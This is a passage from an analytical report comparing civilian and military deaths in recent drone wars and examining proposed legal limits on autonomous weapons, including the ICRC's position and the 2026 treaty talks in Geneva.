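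Most of these drones were probably there to test India's defences. Only about 1 percent carried explosives, according to a single-source estimate in the Indian magazine The Week (2025), which would mean three or four armed drones. Pakistan claimed to have stopped all but one of the drones in India's first wave, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis*. The one that got through damaged an air defence system in Lahore.

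Older weapons caused most of the deaths. Fighting along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, was a major source of casualties on both sides, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May*. Early in the fighting, India's army blamed Pakistani shelling for at least 16 civilian deaths, the BBC reported. The two governments later counted about 40 civilians killed in Pakistan and 21 in India, plus roughly 20 soldiers and border guards across both countries. India says it killed many more Pakistani soldiers than Pakistan reports. Layton notes that disinformation made the conflict hard to follow at the time, and some of the facts are still disputed.

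In the wargames, people reacted mildly to the loss of a drone, and India and Pakistan both tolerated many such losses. But the drone waves of 8 and 9 May didn't prevent escalation, and by 10 May each country was firing missiles at the other's military bases. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire that day, after pressure from the United States and other governments.

### Israel and Iran, June 2025

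The 12-day war began on 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and air defences. Israeli agents launched small explosive drones from inside Iran that night. Israel later used larger drones alongside crewed jets to hunt missile launchers. Iran shot down several of the larger drones, but Israel reported losing no pilots.

Iran launched roughly 1,000 drones and 550 ballistic missiles. Israel and its allies shot down nearly all the drones, most of them long before they reached a town, and Israel's military acknowledged only one drone hit on a house, which injured nobody. The missiles were harder to stop, and a few dozen struck built-up areas. They caused nearly all of the roughly 30 deaths in Israel, including that of one off-duty soldier.

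Far more people died in Iran, mostly in Israeli air strikes. Iran's government counted about 1,060 dead, 276 of them civilians. HRANA, an Iranian human rights group based in the United States, counted 1,190, made up of 436 civilians, 435 military personnel and 319 people it couldn't classify. The two totals are fairly close, but the counts differ on who was a civilian. Iran also restricted reporting during the war, and its toll is much less certain than Israel's.

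### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

Armenia and Azerbaijan fought for 44 days in autumn 2020 over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan that ethnic Armenians then controlled. Azerbaijan had Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones, which fire small guided missiles, and Israeli Harop drones, which dive onto radars. Armenia had few armed drones, and much of its air defence was Soviet-era. Azerbaijan flew old, uncrewed An-2 biplanes towards Armenian positions. When the defenders switched on their radars or fired, Azerbaijani drones attacked them.

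Azerbaijan had a lopsided advantage in machines, but military deaths were more evenly split. About 3,800 Armenian and 2,900 Azerbaijani soldiers died, so Azerbaijan suffered more than 40 percent of the military deaths even though it won. It still had to send infantry through the hills, and its troops captured the key town of Shusha in close combat. The drones may have saved many Azerbaijani soldiers, but the war was still very dangerous for its troops.

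Fewer than 200 civilians died in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, split fairly evenly between the two sides, so Armenian forces, which had few drones, killed about as many civilians as Azerbaijani forces, which had many. Old weapons caused most of the deaths. Armenian forces hit the Azerbaijani city of Ganja with ballistic missiles, and cluster rockets killed at least 21 people in Barda in one day. Azerbaijani rockets and artillery struck Stepanakert, the region's main city.

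Calcara and colleagues argued in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) that drones did well in the Nagorno-Karabakh war because Armenian defences were outdated and poorly coordinated, and that modern defences would have made drones much less effective. Israel's record against Iranian drones in June 2025 fits that argument.

### The five wars side by side

| War | Balance of drones | Defences against drones | Length | Military deaths | Civilian deaths | Main cause of civilian deaths |
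|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | Both sides have long-range drones | Weak, above all for civilians | Since April 2023 | Unknown | At least 2,230 in ten months of 2026 | Drones in 2026; ground attacks, shelling and air strikes before |
| Myanmar | Rebels ahead at first, army since early 2025 | Jammers at army bases; rebels have little | Since 2021 | Unknown | At least 702 in six months, attributed to the army | Air attacks, probably most of them crewed |
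| India and Pakistan | Hundreds used, few of Pakistan's armed | Strong on both sides | 4 days | About 20, disputed | About 60 | Shelling, air strikes and missiles |
| Israel and Iran | Both had many | Very strong in Israel; Iran's failed early | 12 days | At least 435 in Iran, 1 in Israel | At least 276 in Iran, about 30 in Israel | Air strikes in Iran, missiles in Israel |
| Nagorno-Karabakh | Azerbaijan far ahead | Armenian defences outdated | 44 days | About 6,700 | Fewer than 200 | Rockets, missiles and artillery |

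The civilian figures for Sudan and Myanmar cover only part of each war, and only deaths that the UN could confirm. The figures for the three short wars come mainly from the warring governments.

### What best predicts harm to civilians

The number of drones used is a poor guide to the number of people killed. Iran sent about 1,000 drones at Israel, and they killed nobody, or almost nobody. In Sudan, 515 recorded strikes killed at least 2,670 people in 2025. Myanmar's army carried out slightly more recorded strikes up to May 2025, but they killed about one person for every three strikes, compared with five people per strike in Sudan. A small quadcopter with a grenade and a large drone with guided bombs each count as one drone, and a bomb kills more people in a crowded market than in a field.

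Air defence explains much more about the harm from drones. Israel had radar, jets, missiles and public shelters, and its allies helped shoot drones down far from its borders. People in most Sudanese towns had none of this protection. The Gulf states' experience in 2026 also suggests that good defences save many lives. But Indian and Pakistani gunners who could stop drones couldn't stop the artillery shells landing on border villages.

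In the 12-day war, Iran lost control of its skies and had at least nine times as many civilian deaths as Israel. But Iran also has about nine times as many people, so by the government's count an average Iranian's risk of dying was close to an average Israeli's. HRANA's count would make the Iranian's risk at least 50% higher. The two sides also used different weapons and chose different targets, so air defence alone can't explain the difference in deaths.

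The total number of civilians killed depends most on how long a war lasts. Civilians died fastest in the shortest wars, at about 15 a day between India and Pakistan and 25 to 40 a day between Israel and Iran. The documented rates are about seven a day in Sudan in 2026 and four a day in Myanmar. At Sudan's rate, nine days of war kill more civilians than the whole India–Pakistan conflict did.

The evidence from these wars on whether drones prolong fighting is mixed. Neither side in Sudan is close to victory, according to ACLED, and both can keep replacing their drones, as Gartzke's theory would predict. But Myanmar's war had already lasted about three years when the army began to catch up in drones, so two-sided automation can't have caused the long stalemate there. India and Pakistan both had drones, as did Israel and Iran, and both wars ended within days under heavy outside pressure. Azerbaijan's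 quick victory suggests that a large advantage in drones can shorten a war, although Azerbaijan also had more soldiers, money and other modern weapons.

Willingness to attack civilians is the hardest factor to measure. Inferring it from civilian deaths and then using it to explain those deaths is circular. Better evidence comes from what the same forces do without drones. In Sudan, fighters on both sides have executed unarmed people at close range, where they could hardly have mistaken them for military targets. In Myanmar, fires set since the coup have destroyed more than 125,000 homes, mainly in places the army was raiding, and the army's mass killings killed more than 450 civilians in the first half of 2026, according to ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military’s new leadership* (2026). Tearline, using ACLED data, found that a third of the army's air and drone strikes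 in north-central Myanmar targeted civilians.

The attackers' willingness to hit civilians explains the repeated drone strikes on Sudan's markets better than the number of drones does. In the long wars, civilians suffer most where an attacker is willing to hit them and nothing stops it. The number of drones seems to matter less, at least once the attacker has enough to strike regularly. The short wars show that missiles, jets and artillery can also kill many civilians quickly, even when drones hurt hardly anyone.

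### Why five wars can't settle it

If each of these four factors is either high or low, there are 16 possible combinations, and five wars can cover at most five of them. Sudan and Myanmar are both long wars in which armed forces deliberately attack civilians, who have little air defence. If either war had been short, or its towns had been well protected, the comparison would be better evidence of which factor caused the harm.

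How a war is going also affects how much armies invest in drones. Myanmar's army invested in them partly because it was losing ground and couldn't recruit enough soldiers, according to ACLED. A researcher who found more drones in armies that were doing badly might wrongly conclude that the drones had made things worse. These five wars also drew attention partly because of their drones, so a fair test would include fighting in which neither side had many, as in Ukraine in 2022, the deadliest year of that war for civilians.

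Counts of drone attacks and deaths across many countries don't establish cause and effect. Recorded drone attacks worldwide rose from an estimated 4,525 in 2023 to 19,704 in 2024, according to an analysis of ACLED data in Just Security, though some of that rise may reflect better reporting. Verified civilian deaths in Ukraine, one of the main drone wars, rose by only 6 percent over the same period. In Africa, the research group Drone Wars UK documented at least 943 civilians killed in 50 drone incidents between November 2021 and November 2024, more than half of them in Ethiopia, Swissinfo reported. That is about 19 deaths per incident, but the list includes only incidents in which civilians died, so it doesn't show how often drone strikes kill no civilians.

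No statistical study across countries seems to have tested whether automating both sides of a war raises or lowers total casualties. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2022) comes close, using data from 2001 to 2019 on 18 countries that had armed drones. It found that countries suffered significantly less terrorism after they got the drones. But it didn't count the people those drones killed, and its data end before both sides in a war commonly had large numbers of drones.

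Such a study could compare districts within each war, month by month, before and after drones arrived on one side and then on both. Comparing a district with itself would remove lasting differences between countries, such as how readily an army attacks civilians. The comparison could still badly mislead, because commanders send drones where the fighting is heaviest, and more people would have died there anyway. The best way to address this would be to study sudden changes in drone supply that were unrelated to the fighting in a particular district. China's closure of some border crossings to Myanmar might be one such change, if it cut off drones to some rebel groups and not others. The researcher would also need separate death counts for soldiers and civilians, which don't exist for most districts in Sudan or Myanmar.

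## Rules that would let machines attack machines but not people

A treaty could replace armies' own policies on autonomous drones with a common rule. If automation spares people only when machines aim at other machines, the simplest rule would let autonomous drones attack only machines.

John Canning, a chief engineer at a US Navy weapons centre, proposed such a rule in 2006 in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*. An armed robot would find and destroy enemy weapons by itself, but a human operator would take over whenever the target was a person. The robot would first warn enemy soldiers that it was about to destroy their weapons, so they could drop them and survive.

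Canning meant his rule to make large robot forces practical as well as to spare people. The United States kept an operator assigned to every armed robot to avoid accidental killings, and he called this a "performance- and cost-killer" for anyone who wanted to use robots in large numbers.

Canning pointed out that the US military already had weapons that targeted other machines, such as the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship, and the CAPTOR mine, which released a torpedo when it detected a submarine. His rule limits only what a machine may aim at, and he acknowledged that people might still die "as a secondary consequence of going after the weapon of war". A submarine, for example, can have more than a hundred people on board. Canning also wanted robots to destroy the source of any incoming fire. If that source is a soldier with a rifle, destroying the weapon will often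 mean killing the soldier.

### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, draws a similar line to protect people. In 2021 it called for new law that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, ban those that target people, and regulate the rest (summarised in Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*). The ICRC (2026) has since stressed that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons.

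A legal paper from the ICRC (2026) explains the organization's proposed limits on the weapons that would remain legal. These weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. Armies could use them only where no civilians are present, and only for a limited time, over a limited area and for a limited number of strikes. A person would have to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off.

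The limits on time and area matter because mistakes multiply:

Expected wrong strikes = civilian vehicles entering each square kilometre per hour × area × hours × error rate

As an invented example, suppose one civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre every ten hours, and the software wrongly attacks 2 percent of those it encounters. A group of drones that searches 10 square kilometres for one hour will make 0.02 wrong strikes on average. If the group searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours, and has enough drones to keep attacking, the average rises to two. The same software can therefore make a hundred times as many wrong strikes when an army uses it over a larger area and for longer.

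The main arguments for banning attacks on people concern surrender and injury. A soldier putting down a rifle can look to a sensor much like one about to fire it. Wounded soldiers may lie still, crawl or wave their arms, and the law protects them once they can no longer fight. The ICRC doubts that software can recognise surrender or injury from a general description of a target. If an army sent out large numbers of weapons that relied on such software, they could keep attacking the wounded until nobody was left alive.

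The ICRC doesn't count a drone with terminal guidance as an autonomous weapon, so the ban would prevent few of the deaths in Ukraine, where people still choose most targets. It also wouldn't affect pilots who deliberately attack civilians, which is already a crime. Its main purpose is to stop a kind of weapon before armies depend on it.

### Drones, pilots and trucks under existing law

Three existing rules govern every attack, whatever the weapon. Under the rule of distinction, an army may attack only combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at that moment. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.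 The third rule requires precautions, such as checking the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

A Shahed attack drone is a weapon, so it is always a military objective. A camera drone like those farmers and journalists fly becomes a military objective only when an army uses it. A soldier who pilots a drone is a lawful target even in a cellar far from the front, but not after surrendering or being badly wounded. A civilian who flies attack drones for an army loses protection from attack while doing so.

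Supply vehicles are harder to classify. An armoured troop carrier is military by nature, but a pickup an army has borrowed is a target only while the army is using it. Once the owner has it back, it is civilian again, though it looks the same. When there is doubt about something that normally has a civilian purpose, the attacker must presume it is civilian.

These judgements are harder with an autonomous weapon because its user doesn't know what it will hit, or when. Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. The ICRC's view is that it begins when a person switches the weapon on, so that person must judge in advance every strike it might make. The ICRC also considers it indiscriminate, and so illegal under existing law, to use such a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could be expected to set it off.

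The duty to take precautions also applies to drones like the Hornet. The ICRC argues that if an army could feasibly use a weapon that lets a person stop the attack, it may have to choose that weapon over an autonomous one. By that reasoning, an operator with a working satellite link shouldn't let the software approve strikes just to save time. The argument is weaker where jamming has cut every link, because human approval may not be feasible there.

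None of these rules distinguishes weapons from soldiers as Canning did. His presentation quotes Major Craig Burton, a US Air Force lawyer, as saying that in many situations an army may target a gun or the person holding it, and "legally there's no difference". A rule protecting soldiers from autonomous weapons would therefore be a new restriction, unless the ICRC is right that such weapons can hardly ever meet the existing rules.

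### Testing the rule on real targets

The table applies the ICRC's proposed limits to targets that are common in Ukraine. The last column assumes that software chooses the target.

| Target | Who could be hurt | Would the ICRC's limits allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed over open ground | Almost nobody | Yes |
| Shahed over a city | People below | Apparently not, because civilians are present |
| Tank or armoured troop carrier | Its crew and passengers | Yes, away from civilians |
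| Pickup carrying army supplies | The driver | No, since it is a target only because of its use |
| Cellar used by a drone crew | The crew and perhaps residents | No, for the same reason |
| Ground robot | Possibly a wounded soldier on board | Unclear |

Only the first target clearly fits the idea of machines fighting machines. Under the ICRC's proposed ban, an autonomous weapon could still legally kill everyone in a tank, because the ban covers only weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target description represents a person. The crew would have no chance to surrender unless the weapon gave the kind of warning Canning imagined, and a drone diving at 100 kilometres an hour could hardly give one.

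Even a rule that let weapons attack only ground robots would put people at risk, because Ukraine also uses these robots to evacuate the wounded, whom the law protects. A weapon that attacks anything shaped like a ground robot would also hit the ones carrying the wounded. To avoid those, it would have to detect whether someone was lying on top, perhaps under a blanket.

Cities are the most awkward case for the ICRC's proposed condition that no civilians be present. The law defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence", so shooting down a drone is also an attack, and the defender must consider where the debris will fall. Debris has killed people in the United Arab Emirates, though interception very probably saved many more. If states adopted this condition, they couldn't use a fully automatic air defence system to protect a city, where it might do the most good.

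An exception for weapons that attack only incoming drones and missiles would solve most of this problem. Ukraine's automated interceptor avoids it differently: an operator picks each drone it attacks, so it isn't an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. That works as long as there are enough operators for the number of drones arriving at once.

Even with an air defence exception, the rule would leave autonomous weapons little to attack near the front. Russian soldiers there mostly move on foot in small groups, and both armies depend on pickups and motorcycles. Because so few targets would remain, the rule would protect many people, but armies would also have reason to resist it.

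### Is existing law enough?

Russia has argued at the United Nations that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary rules to a treaty. The ICRC says in its own paper that its proposals are grounded in existing law and that careful legal review of new weapons should already produce many of the same limits, which partly supports the Russian argument. A government that already breaks the law by attacking civilians might also ignore a new treaty.

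Supporters of this view can also point out that armies have long relied on weapons that guide themselves. *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* gives the example of the Javelin, an anti-tank missile that needs no guidance from the soldier after firing. But the soldier chooses the tank before launch, so the Javelin doesn't meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Its long record is little evidence of how weapons that search for their own targets would perform.

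Governments disagree about what the existing law requires, which is the best answer to the Russian position. Landmines show why a specific rule can help. The law already forbade indiscriminate attacks when states first restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. Most states still found these rules inadequate, and in 1997 they agreed to ban mines that a person sets off. They left anti-vehicle mines legal, a distinction close to the one Canning drew.

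A specific rule may also be easier to enforce. Investigators may need only a weapon's software to show that it was built to hunt people, whereas to show that an attack was disproportionate they need to know what the commander expected. Ukrainian investigators have read the list of target types in the code of captured Molniya drones. However, Russia could encrypt the next version, and an army could delete people from the list before an inspection and put them back afterwards.

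### Can a jammed army afford restraint?

An army whose communications are jammed could reasonably object that requiring a person to approve each attack favors the side with better jammers. It could also say that waiting for approval gets its own soldiers killed.

Much of this objection doesn't apply to the ICRC's proposal, which would allow terminal guidance against any lawful target that a person has chosen. A drone could also find and attack tanks or radars without a communications link, provided no civilians were nearby and someone could still supervise it. The ICRC paper would allow a weapon that can't receive an order to stop only if it can disable or destroy itself.

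The army would still have to give up autonomous attacks on infantry and pickups, which is a real loss, especially for an army short of pilots. The best argument for accepting that loss is that the enemy would give up the same attacks. Suppose autonomous hunting would let each army cause 1,000 more casualties a month. If both obey the rule, each is spared those casualties, but if only one obeys, it suffers the extra 1,000 and inflicts no extra casualties in return.

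Both armies are therefore safer if both obey, but neither will want to obey alone. Trust would be hard to build because breaking the rule might take only a change of settings. Canning's design included a "Dial-a-Level" of autonomy, which let one robot switch between attacking by itself and waiting for an operator. The mine ban faces a similar problem. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, decided to leave it because they felt threatened.

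### The negotiations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so one government can block a decision.

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions don't bind states. The UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president jointly asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. After that appeal, 152 states voted for a resolution on the subject, according to *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*. Stop Killer Robots (2025), which campaigns for a treaty, reported that 156 states supported another resolution in 2025. In that resolution, the General Assembly asked the convention's members to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view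 to future negotiations", but it set no deadline for a treaty.

While support grew, the draft's limits on targets became weaker. Versions from May and December 2025 would have limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. The July 2026 version dropped that limit and contained no ban on targeting people, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It would still have banned weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it called for human judgement and control. But a weapon that met those conditions could have been used against soldiers or pickup trucks.

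The ICRC asked states to restore the limit on objects and add a ban on weapons triggered by "one or more persons", but it considered the July draft good enough to start negotiations. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the 128 states agreed in early September on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons.

The convention's Review Conference in Geneva then had to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted one and proposed negotiating it within a year. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The talks ended after an all-night session, just before 5 a.m. on 21 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections*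 (2026), which relayed reporting by the Guardian.

The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the convention's expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an agreement, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the result, and Stop Killer Robots complained that it would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

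The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did with landmines in 1997. They would not need Russian or American consent, but neither country joined the mine ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind a hundred governments and still leave out Russia, which has already used drones that select their own targets over a city.
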